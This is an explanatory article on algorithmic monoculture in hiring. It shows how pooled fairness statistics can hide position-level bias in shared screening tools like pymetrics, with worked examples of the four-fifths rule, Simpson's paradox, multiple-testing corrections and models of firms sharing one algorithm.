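# Algorithmic monoculture in hiring, and how pooled fairness tests can hide bias in individual jobs

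## How shared screening tools work and how their fairness is measured

Large employers receive far more job applications than their staff can read, and most use software to sort applicants before a recruiter considers anyone. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship, and Google received more than 3 million applications that year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Many employers buy the software from a vendor, a company that builds screening models and sells their recommendations, and one vendor can serve hundreds of employers. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built in similar ways from similar data. The opposite is a polyculture, in which employers use different and largely independent algorithms.

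Some screening tools are simple filters that reject every applicant without a college degree or with a gap in employment. Others are machine-learning models that score CVs, recorded interviews or, in the case of the vendor pymetrics, the way people play short online games. Outsiders rarely see such models at work, but pymetrics gave its records to independent researchers. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models screened between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A "position" here means one job opening, or one job at one employer.

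### From application to label

Suppose someone applies for an analyst job at a bank that uses pymetrics. The bank sends her to the vendor's platform to play games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. In one game, meant to measure her tolerance for risk, she pops balloons. The platform turns her play into a long list of numbers, called features, and the model for that position converts them into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 gives the label "recommend", and a score below 0.5 gives "do not recommend". The bank uses the label when it decides whom to interview. Some clients prefer finer grades, such as red, yellow and green or five tiers, but pymetrics uses the two labels when it publishes results.

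The bank can still advance an applicant labeled "do not recommend", but it is likely to reject them because there are so many recommended applicants. The average position in the records drew 2,404 applications, and the models labeled an average of 41.8% of them "do not recommend". A recruiter at a position with these averages would have about 1,400 recommended applicants to work through before opening any of the other 1,000 files. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection.

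They inferred this without observing what hiring managers did with the labels. They cite earlier research on smaller applicant pools, where people ranked in the bottom half reached the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. The assumption is safest for jobs that attract thousands of applicants.

### How pymetrics builds a model

For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into two classes. The positive examples are the gameplay features of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and the negative examples are random profiles from pymetrics' database. The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as positive examples.

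The score estimates how closely an applicant's gameplay resembles that of people already in the job, compared with people in the database generally. Whether it also identifies people who would do the job well depends on which employees the employer chose and on whether gameplay has much to do with the work, which other researchers have questioned. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicant quality or of the models' accuracy, so their data cannot show whether it does.

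The model does not receive an applicant's name, gender, race or age. This prevents the best-known form of bias, in which a recruiter or a CV-reading program reacts to a name like Jamal or a line about college softball. pymetrics also tries to remove group disparities from each model it produces. But a model can still select groups at different rates if they play the games differently on average. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggests this could happen with the balloon game, because risk aversion looks different in someone at the poverty line than in someone who has never missed a meal. She adds that the employees used as positive examples probably come from workforces that were not very diverse. She offers both as conjectures and says the study contains no causal evidence.

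Applicants play either 12 or 16 games, 12 of which are the same for every pymetrics position. The vendor stores the resulting features and reuses them if the person applies to another of its positions within 330 days. Someone who plays on 1 January will therefore have the same features in every pymetrics application until late November, even if she was distracted when she played.

### Full and partial monoculture

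In a full monoculture, several employers use the same model. pymetrics models are deterministic, meaning identical features always produce the same score. If a second company applies the same model to an applicant's stored gameplay, she gets the same result again and may not realize that she was evaluated only once. Bommasani and colleagues, who call full monoculture "total" monoculture, identified 42 models used by more than one company.

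Partial monoculture is the looser case, in which different models share a method and much of their data. Kathleen Creel, another of the researchers, describes it to Smith as the weaker but more typical form. A bank's model for analysts is trained on data from different employees than a manufacturer's model for engineers. But the two models share the 12 common games, the database of negative examples and the training procedure, and within the 330-day window they also receive the same features for a given applicant. Whether they produce the same result depends on how similarly they weight those features. Two models trained on very different workforces might disagree quite often, so the effect of partial monoculture has to be measured rather than inferred from its definition.

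Models from different vendors can share parts too. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* described tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Talenteria says on its website that it uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for tasks including initial candidate screening, but it is unclear how much its scores depend on ChatGPT. Any other vendor that built its screening on the same language model would share that component with Talenteria, even if the two had no customers in common.

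A shared component does not always produce the same result, however. Privacy International submitted identical CVs to identical job listings and got different scores on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Such noise is a poor way to treat applicants, but it weakens the link between one rejection and the next. A deterministic model applied to stored features gives the same score each time.

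### What is known about vendor concentration

The most quoted figure in this field is that over 90% of employers screen applicants with algorithms. It comes from a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, published in September 2021 in *Hidden Workers* by Fuller, Raman and colleagues. Of the employers surveyed, 94% used a recruiting system to filter or rank applicants at the first stage for middle-skill jobs, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. A system that only checks for a degree counts towards those percentages.

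Some later accounts state the survey's finding more strongly. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as showing that over 90% of US employers "rely on hiring algorithms". Their summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), states that the same share uses "AI screening tools", which goes well beyond what the survey established. The World Economic Forum article, which promotes an AI interviewer made by the company micro1, keeps the broader wording, "some form of automated system", but adds that about 88% of companies use some form of AI for initial screening. Fuller and colleagues also report 88%, perhaps coincidentally, but as the share of employers who agreed that their hiring process screens out qualified high-skill candidates for failing to match the exact criteria in the job description.

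Employers can widely use screening software without creating a monoculture, since 90% of them could each run a different filter. Measuring concentration requires evidence about particular vendors, and most of the public evidence concerns HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments. In May 2023 it bought a competitor, Modern Hire. The trade publication UNLEASH (2023) reported that the merged company served over 60% of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest US companies by revenue, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. HireVue had more than 700 clients and Modern Hire had 450, with less than 2% overlap, so the purchase put two almost separate sets of employers under one vendor.

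Hirevue's own figures for how much of the Fortune 100 it serves range from 40% to over 60%. When it announced the merger, the company claimed 1,150 customers and "over half" of the Fortune 100. In June 2026, it reported more than 1,150 customers and over 60% of the Fortune 100 (Hirevue, 2026), but an undated customer page on its site lists "1,000+" customers and 40%. The company also repeated its figure for federal agencies in July 2025, saying it "has enabled hiring" at eight of the ten, which could include past clients (Hirevue, 2025).

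Client counts are only a rough guide to monoculture. HireVue also sells interview scheduling, and an employer that buys only that does not share a screening model with other clients. The counts also leave out how many applications each client puts through a model, which an applicant would want to know. Bommasani and colleagues treat the prevalence of monoculture in hiring as an open question and recommend that government agencies monitor it.

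Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reported on a California lawsuit whose plaintiff alleges that software from the vendor Workday blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him. A long run of rejections can also come from many employers deciding separately. Distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the number of rejections with the number that separate decisions would produce.

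### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and adverse impact

Under US disparate-impact law, based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

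Fairness measurements usually start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the screening tool recommends. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. The four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance, so "adverse impact" here means that the ratio is below 0.8 and the disparity is unlikely to be due to chance.

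Take a position with 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The tool recommends 120 people from A and 45 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio for B is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which falls below four-fifths. For significance, the standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the amount of random variation to expect in a gap of that kind:

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

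In the formula, 0.55 is the selection rate for both groups combined (165 out of 300), and 0.45 is 1 − 0.55. If the tool had no underlying tendency to favour either group, the result would reach 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty. The result here is above 1.96, so this position shows adverse impact against B.

If the position had only 40 applicants from A and 20 from B, with the same selection rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but z would drop to about 1.1 and the position would no longer meet the definition. With 2,000 and 1,000 applicants and selection rates of 60% and 54%, z is about 3.1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but the ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. A test can miss a real disparity in a position with few applicants, which is one reason an analyst might merge many positions into a single test.

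Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The legal standing of the EEOC's guidelines is in doubt. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reported in June that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had found them unconstitutional because they allow liability for disparate effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The EEOC has since sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The impact ratio would still be usable as a measurement if the guidelines were withdrawn.

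### Two separate questions

Shared screening tools may reject the same individuals at employer after employer. Systemic rejection means being turned down by every screening an applicant goes through. Some of it will happen under any arrangement, so the test is whether it exceeds the independence baseline, the rate expected if decisions for each position were made independently at that position's selection rate. The tools may also be biased against groups in ways that a pooled analysis, which merges applications to many positions before computing selection rates, misses but a position-level analysis, which tests each position separately, detects. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns offset each other in the average.

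Either problem can occur without the other. If two employers share one model that recommends exactly half of every racial group, the impact ratio is 1 at both employers, and neither kind of fairness test will detect bias. But half of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both, compared with a quarter if the employers' decisions were independent. In the warehouse and finance example, by contrast, the bias in each job would remain even if the two employers used unrelated models and made independent decisions.

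The two questions also require different records. A position-level fairness test needs each applicant's race or gender and the position they applied for, and an employer can run one on its own files. Measuring systemic rejection requires following the same person across employers, which no single employer can do. The pymetrics records allow both analyses because each applicant has one identifier across all 156 employers. In these records, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact that pooled figures had masked, as well as more systemic rejection than the baseline predicts.

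## The arithmetic of pooled and separate fairness tests

A group's pooled selection rate is a weighted average of its selection rates at the separate positions. The weights are the shares of the group's applications that go to each position. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for m positions. Group X sends a share a₁ of its applications to position 1, where the tool recommends a fraction x₁ of them, a share a₂ to position 2, where it recommends a fraction x₂, and so on. Group Y has its own shares b₁, b₂, … and its own rates y₁, y₂, …. Then:

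Pooled rate of X = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₘxₘ

Pooled rate of Y = b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + … + bₘyₘ

These two rates can differ because the tool recommends the groups at different rates within positions, or because the groups apply to different positions. The pooled gap, Y's rate minus X's, splits exactly into two parts:

Within-position part = the sum, over all positions j, of ½(aⱼ + bⱼ) × (yⱼ − xⱼ)

Composition part = the sum, over all positions j, of (bⱼ − aⱼ) × ½(xⱼ + yⱼ)

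The within-position part is the sum of the gaps at each position, weighted by the average of the two groups' shares of applications sent there. The composition part is the sum of the differences between the two groups' shares, weighted by how easy each position is to pass. An analyst could choose other weights, such as Y's shares alone, which would change the two parts somewhat. Whatever the weights, gaps of opposite sign offset each other in the within-position part.

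### Cancellation and dilution

In the warehouse and finance example, suppose each job has 500 applicants from group X and 500 from group Y. For the warehouse job, the tool recommends 60% of X and 40% of Y. For the finance job, it recommends 40% of X and 60% of Y. Across both jobs, it recommends 500 of the 1,000 applications from each group, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.0. But the ratio within each job is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, against Y in the warehouse and against X in finance. With this many applicants, z is 6.3 in each job. Both jobs show adverse impact, but the pooled test shows none because the two disparities cancel exactly.

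Bommasani and colleagues give the more extreme analogy of a tool that recommends only men for doctor positions and only women for nurse positions. Such a tool could still select men and women at the same rate overall. Bana told Smith that the warehouse and finance example was "roughly the pattern we found" in the pymetrics data. A pooled figure that shows no disparity can't establish that pattern by itself, because dilution can also produce such a figure.

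Pooling can dilute a gap in some jobs even when no other job has a gap in the opposite direction. Suppose ten jobs each attract 100 applicants from each group, and the tool recommends 60% of Y in all of them. It also recommends 60% of X in eight jobs, but only 30% in the other two. Those two jobs each have an impact ratio of 0.5 and a z of 4.3. Over all ten, X's rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, and the ratio is 0.9. The pooled gap is statistically significant (z is 2.7) but too small to count as adverse impact under the 0.8 guideline. The tool could halve X's rate in four of the ten jobs and the pooled ratio would still be exactly 0.8. The ratio would fall below the guideline only if the tool did this in at least five jobs.

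In both examples, X and Y spread their applications over the jobs in the same proportions. When they do, the pooled ratio of X's rate to Y's must lie between the lowest and highest separate ratios, according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). Pooling can therefore understate the disparity in the worst job but cannot overstate it.

### Composition effects

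That guarantee fails when the groups apply to the jobs in different proportions. Suppose 80% of applicants from each group are recommended for one job and 20% for another. If 80% of X's applications go to the job with the lower rate and 80% of Y's go to the job with the higher rate, X's pooled rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%, and Y's is 68%. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although both groups are recommended at the same rate within each job. The composition part accounts for the whole 36-point gap, so the within-position part is zero.

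The same thing can happen when an analyst merges years. Mitratech, a company that sells compliance software, gives the example of a hiring test that men and women passed at the same rate each year, 50% in 2017 and 20% in 2018. Of the 500 men, 400 took the test in 2017, while the 200 women were split evenly between the years. The merged pass rates are 44% for men and 35% for women. The impact ratio is just under 0.8 and z is about 2.2, so the merged data meet the definition of adverse impact even though neither year had a gap.

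Differences in where groups apply can also hide a disparity that exists in every job. Suppose the recommendation rate for the easier job is 80% for Y and 60% for X, and the rate for the harder job is 40% for Y and 30% for X. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both jobs. If X sends 80% of its applications to the easier job and Y sends only 35%, both groups have a pooled rate of 54%. The within-position part is about 16 points against X, and a composition part of the same size in X's favour cancels it.

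Statisticians call a result like this Simpson's paradox. In its standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls association reversal, the separate gaps all point the same way (or are all zero) and the pooled gap does not match them. The entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) in which randomly generated data showed a reversal at most about 3% of the time, but it notes that this figure is informative only if real data resemble the random data. The figure also leaves out cancellation, where the separate gaps point in different directions. It therefore gives little reason to trust a pooled fairness test.

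### The Berkeley admissions data

The best-known real example of a composition effect comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. For fall 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women (rates also given in the University of Toronto teaching handout *Confounding variables and Simpson’s paradox*). The impact ratio was close to 0.8 and z was nearly 10, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

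But Berkeley made its decisions separately for each major. A textbook extract by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the admissions numbers for the six largest majors, which together received over a third of all applications. The last column adds the impact ratio for whichever sex had the lower admission rate.

| Department | Men: applicants | Men: admitted | Women: applicants | Women: admitted | Impact ratio |
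|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 0.76 (men) |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 0.93 (men) |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 0.92 (women) |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 0.94 (men) |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 0.86 (women) |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 0.86 (men) |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 0.67 (women) |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. The rounded rates in the table give a pooled gap of about 14 points in men's favour. This combines a composition part of nearly 18 points in men's favour with a within-department part of 3.5 points in women's favour. Freedman and colleagues make a similar correction by weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its share of all applicants. The average admission rates are then 39% for men and 43% for women.

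A pooled analysis of these six departments therefore finds adverse impact against women. Separate tests find adverse impact only in department A, where it is against men (z is about 4). Across the whole campus, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found a significant disparity against women in four of 85 departments and against men in six.

Admission rates do not explain the composition part. Women may have preferred the crowded departments, or their earlier schooling may have led them there. In hiring, an employer could produce a composition effect by advertising the jobs that are easier to get mainly to men, or by directing women's applications to the openings with the most competition. A position-level test would not detect either practice, because it measures only how the tool treats the people who reach each position.

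### How many applicants a separate test needs

Separate tests work with smaller numbers. In general form, the z-test from the earlier example, which Bommasani and colleagues also use, is:

z = (y − x) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/k))

Here n and k are the two groups' numbers of applicants, and p is their combined selection rate. Suppose the groups are the same size and the algorithm recommends 50% of Y and 40% of X for a position, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. Then p is 0.45, and z = 0.10 / √(0.495 / n). For z to reach 1.96, n must be 0.495 × (1.96 / 0.10)², or about 190 applicants in each group.

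Even 190 applicants per group are too few to detect such a gap reliably. If the tool's underlying rates are 50% and 40%, the observed gap will be below 10 points about half the time, and the test will not detect it. To detect it 80% of the time, an analyst needs about 390 per group.

The central study includes positions where as few as 30 applicants reported their race. Even with 30 applicants in each of two groups, only very large gaps reach significance. If the tool recommends 15 of the 30 applicants from Y, the gap is significant only if it recommends 7 or fewer from X, which is an impact ratio below 0.5. With 8 from X, z is only 1.86.

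Merging positions produces larger samples, but a court may not accept it. DCI Consulting (2014), a firm that advises federal contractors on such analyses, described the *Lopez* case, in which merging data might have changed the result. The judge refused to merge records across municipalities, because their applicant pools might not be similar, or across years, because the same people might appear twice. DCI Consulting considers merging reasonable when the applicants and the circumstances of selection are similar, and warns of Simpson's paradox when they are not.

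In very large samples, by contrast, tiny differences can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% give a z of about 2.2, though the impact ratio is 0.99. The US labor agency that oversees federal contractors warns that "a virtually unnoticeable disparity" can be statistically significant because the data set is large, and it recommends considering practical significance as well. SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, quotes this guidance. One way to follow it is to also require an impact ratio below 0.8, but that threshold is a convention, and a ratio of 0.82 at a job with 100,000 applicants could affect thousands of people.

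### Testing hundreds of positions at once

About one test in twenty gives a z beyond 1.96 by chance, so about 50 of 1,000 positions with no underlying disparity will exceed that threshold. Berkeley's ten significant departments are therefore weaker evidence of disparity than they seem, because 85 tests at the usual threshold would produce about four significant results by chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the positions a test flags. It uses each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no underlying disparity. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

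To apply the correction at a level of 0.05, the analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for the p-value at rank k is k × 0.05 / m. The analyst then finds the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and flags that position and every position ranked above it in the list. With ten positions, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below the threshold? |
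|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

Position 4 is the last to meet its threshold, so the analyst flags positions 1 to 4, including position 3, which missed its own threshold. Without correction, the first six positions would count as significant. The older Bonferroni correction, which applies the strictest threshold (0.05 / 10 = 0.005) to every position, would flag only two.

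The procedure misses some real disparities. If only one of 1,000 positions has a clear disparity, that position is flagged only if its p-value falls to about 0.00005 (a z of about 4.1). For observed rates of 50% and 40%, that takes around 800 applicants per group instead of 190. The threshold is less strict where disparities are common. If the procedure flags 100 of the 1,000 positions, the threshold is 0.005, and about 390 applicants per group are enough.

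Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected results as their main ones. They argue that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate only employers whose positions show adverse impact. That seems right for deciding where to look first. But a count of biased positions needs the correction, or some other allowance for false alarms, because it will otherwise include positions that were flagged by chance.

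### Comparing every group with the most selected one

The impact ratio is itself biased in small samples because its denominator is the highest selection rate among the groups, and chance tends to inflate the highest of several rates.

Suppose a position has four groups of 30 applicants and the tool's underlying selection rate is 50% for every group. By chance, the highest of the four observed rates will average about 59%. Each group's impact ratio is its observed rate divided by that highest rate. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution shows that these ratios average about 0.85 across all four groups, and just under 0.8 if the top group, whose ratio is always 1, is excluded. So even a tool that treats all groups equally will typically produce ratios at such a position that look like violations of the four-fifths rule.

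The bias shrinks with more applicants. With 300 in each group the average ratio is about 0.94, and with 3,000 it is about 0.98. The bias is also smaller with fewer groups, and with two groups of 30 the average ratio is about 0.91. The benchmark for an average of position ratios over many small positions should therefore be below 1. In the pymetrics records, White applicants had the highest pooled rate, but their average ratio over positions was only 0.962 because they were not the most selected group in every position.

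The significance test is less affected than the ratio. In large samples with four equal groups and no underlying disparity, any given group will trail the top one by a z of 1.96 or more about 6% of the time. The chance that at least one group will do so is about one in five per position. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction does not fully remove this effect, because the p-values it uses do not account for choosing the reference group after seeing the results.

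One remedy is to fix the reference group in advance or compare each group with all other applicants. Another is to keep the usual ratio but estimate what its average would be if the tool were fair. To do this, the analyst randomly shuffles the group labels among the applicants to each position, recalculates the average ratio, and repeats the process many times. If the real average is well below the shuffled averages, chance variation in the reference group's selection rate is not enough to explain it.

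### Ways to combine positions

Several measures compare groups within each position and then combine the results, so an analyst can avoid both merging all the positions into one table and running a thousand separate tests. With some of these measures, opposite biases in different positions can still cancel out, and unbiased positions can still dilute the bias in others.

The simplest method is to average the impact ratios across jobs. This removes the composition effect, since each ratio compares people who applied for the same job. In the warehouse and finance example, each group has a ratio of 1.0 in one job and 0.67 in the other, so both groups average 0.83. In the dilution example, X's average is 0.9. These averages all pass the four-fifths rule, though an average of 0.83 for both groups is at least a hint that different groups have the highest selection rate in different jobs.

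The shortfall is the number of additional applicants from a group that the tool would have recommended if it had selected that group at the top group's rate. In the dilution example, the shortfall is 30 applicants in each of the two affected jobs, or 60 in all. Bommasani and colleagues add up the shortfall only for positions that show adverse impact, which keeps small random gaps from inflating the total but leaves out real gaps at positions that did not reach the threshold. It also introduces some exaggeration, because a position is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has widened its gap. The shortfall is not a forecast of how many more people would get jobs, because raising one group's rate without lowering another's would give the employer more recommended applicants to choose from.

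#### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel method is a standard way to combine many two-group comparisons. It uses odds, the number of applicants selected divided by the number rejected. At each position, let A and B be the numbers of X's applicants whom the tool selects and rejects, C and D the same numbers for Y, and N the total. The common odds ratio is:

(sum over positions of A × D / N) / (sum over positions of B × C / N)

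A value of 1 means no overall disparity, and a value below 1 means that X does worse. In the composition example, where one job selected 80% of each group and the other selected 20%, the result is exactly 1, compared with a pooled impact ratio of 0.47. The method also combines evidence from positions that are too small to test separately. Twenty positions with ten applicants per group might each show no significant gap, but a consistent gap across all twenty can be significant.

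The common odds ratio does not detect disparities that cancel out across jobs. With 100 applicants per group in each of the warehouse and finance jobs, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal (3,600 + 1,600) / 200 = 26, so the ratio is 1. Mitratech therefore recommends first checking whether the disparity runs in a consistent direction, and advises against aggregating data in which a group is favoured in some events and disfavoured in others. In the dilution example, the common odds ratio is 0.78, although the odds ratio is 0.29 in each of the two affected jobs.

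The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pooled odds ratio, unlike the ratio of selection rates, can fall outside the range of the separate ones even if both groups apply to the jobs in the same proportions. Suppose the applicants in each group split evenly between two jobs. The selection rates are 50% for X and 80% for Y in the first job, and 20% for X and 50% for Y in the second. The odds ratio is 0.25 in each job, but the pooled rates are 35% for X and 65% for Y, which give an odds ratio of 0.29. The Mantel-Haenszel method gives 0.25 here because it compares the groups within each job before combining the results.

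#### Measuring how much the gaps vary

A heterogeneity test checks whether the gaps differ between positions by more than chance would produce. One version takes the logarithm of each position's odds ratio, subtracts the weighted average of these logarithms, and divides the squared difference by that position's sampling variance. The sum of the results over all positions is called Q. If all positions had the same underlying odds ratio, Q would be close to the number of positions minus one.

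For the warehouse and finance jobs, with 100 applicants per group in each, Q is about 15.8. The 5% threshold for two positions is 3.8, so the test detects that the jobs differ even though their average gap is zero. It also detects the differences in the dilution example, where Q is about 28 and the threshold is 16.9. But a tool with the same odds ratio of 0.5 at every position would pass a heterogeneity test, because its bias would not vary. When positions have few applicants, the test can easily miss real differences, so a pass is weak evidence that the positions are safe to merge.

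Howard, Morris and Dunleavy (2017), in *Generalizability Versus Situational Specificity in Adverse Impact Analysis*, respond to a debate in personnel psychology about whether findings from one workplace hold in others. They argue that researchers should examine how much effects vary instead of calling them either general or specific to a situation. For a vendor with hundreds of positions, this is more useful than asking whether all the gaps are identical, since they almost certainly are not.

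Hierarchical models estimate that variation. They treat the underlying gap at each position as a draw from a common distribution, then estimate the distribution's average and spread from all the positions together. The estimate for a single position is a compromise between its observed gap and the average:

estimated gap = B × observed gap + (1 − B) × average gap

B = variance of the underlying gaps / (variance of the underlying gaps + sampling variance at that position)

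Suppose the average gap is 2 points and the underlying gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. A position with 30 applicants per group, selection rates near 50% and an observed gap of 20 points gets a B of about 0.13, so the model reduces its gap to about 4 points. With 1,000 applicants per group, B is about 0.83 and the estimate is 17 points. This prevents positions with few applicants from dominating a list of the largest gaps. But the model will also reduce the estimate for a small position whose true gap is 20 points. Its estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a bell-shaped distribution will fit badly if most positions have no gap and a few have very large ones.

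| Measure | What it detects | What it misses or distorts | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | A widespread gap in one direction, when groups apply to similar jobs | Cancels and dilutes; mixes composition with differences within positions | Totals for each group |
| Average of position ratios | The typical gap within positions | Dilutes; partly cancels; falls below 1 by chance in small positions | Counts by group and position |
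| Share of positions flagged | Large gaps at individual positions, in either direction | Gaps at small positions; the number of people affected | Counts by group and position, preferably hundreds per group |
| Shortfall in recommendations | The number of people affected | Gaps at unflagged positions, if it counts only flagged ones; tends to exaggerate the gaps it counts | Counts by group and position |
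| Mantel-Haenszel common odds ratio | A consistent gap, even across many small positions | Cancels and dilutes | Counts by group and position; small positions are usable |
| Test of heterogeneity | Gaps that vary, including gaps of opposite sign | A gap that is the same everywhere; variation among small positions; which positions are responsible | Counts by group and position, with enough applicants at each |
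| Hierarchical estimates | The average gap, its spread, and steadier estimates for single positions | Shrinks real outliers at small positions; depends on the assumed distribution | Counts for many positions, and a statistical model |

The share of positions flagged is the easiest of these to misread, because it depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. Suppose two vendors both recommend 50% of Y and 35% of X at every position, but one has 50 applicants per group at each position and the other has 1,000. Without a correction for multiple testing, an analyst would flag about a third of the first vendor's positions and nearly all of the second's. A comparison between vendors, or between racial groups with very different numbers of applicants, should therefore report the estimated gaps and their uncertainty alongside the share flagged.

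Every measure except the pooled ratio requires a record of which position each application was for. Once a vendor has combined its clients' applications into a single total for each group, nobody can recover the gaps in individual jobs from those totals. A pooled ratio of 1.0 could come from a tool that treats the groups alike in every job, or from one that selects only men for half the jobs and only women for the rest.

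## Mathematical models and moral arguments about employers sharing an algorithm

If enough employers use the same screening tool, it can change who finds work even if it passes a fairness test at every position. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied this effect with simple models of a hiring market. They disagree about whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out. Much of the disagreement depends on whether they count people who end up without a job or people whose applications no recruiter considers.

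### Two firms and one better ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) introduced the first formal model of employers sharing an algorithm. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a vendor's algorithm. The two firms' evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm makes fewer errors, but it gives every client the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

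Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each wrong pair multiply the probability by 0.5 for the firms' own evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for an evaluator. The average value of a firm's hire is:

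| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm hires better people on average with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it, each averages 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would average if both kept their own evaluators.

Two conditions produce this result. First, if both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's runner-up. If it ranks candidates independently instead, its first choice may be someone the other firm did not hire, and that person is on average better than the runner-up from an equally accurate ranking. Second, the firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best candidate.

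The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, if one firm uses it, the other hires equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator would hire better if its rival also went back to its own. Both firms would therefore hire better if they gave up the algorithm together than if they shared it. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, each firm does strictly better by adopting it, but both would still do better if neither used it.

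The loss in the table is under 0.5%, or about 2.4% of what evaluators add over hiring at random. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm improves hiring even when both firms use it. Under another standard error model, Plackett-Luce, sharing has no effect, and in one simulation with 15 candidates the second firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. In the model, monoculture can lower the quality of hiring without bias or malfunction, but the losses in the known examples with two or three firms are small.

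### Many firms and a fixed number of jobs

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg extended the analysis to many firms and gave applicants their own preferences. Their model has more applicants than jobs, firms of equal size, and applicants who prefer any job to none. They look for a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. In this model's stable matching, every firm has the same cutoff score. Applicants get an offer from each firm where they score above the cutoff, and accept the one they like best.

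The main results appear even in a market with two firms, 250 jobs at each, and 1,000 applicants whose scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the firms share one score per applicant, a cutoff of 0.5 fills the 500 jobs. If each firm draws its own score, applicants get a second chance and go jobless only if both scores fall below the cutoff. There are still only 500 jobs, so half the applicants must go jobless. The cutoff c must therefore satisfy c² = 0.5, which raises it to about 0.71 at each firm.

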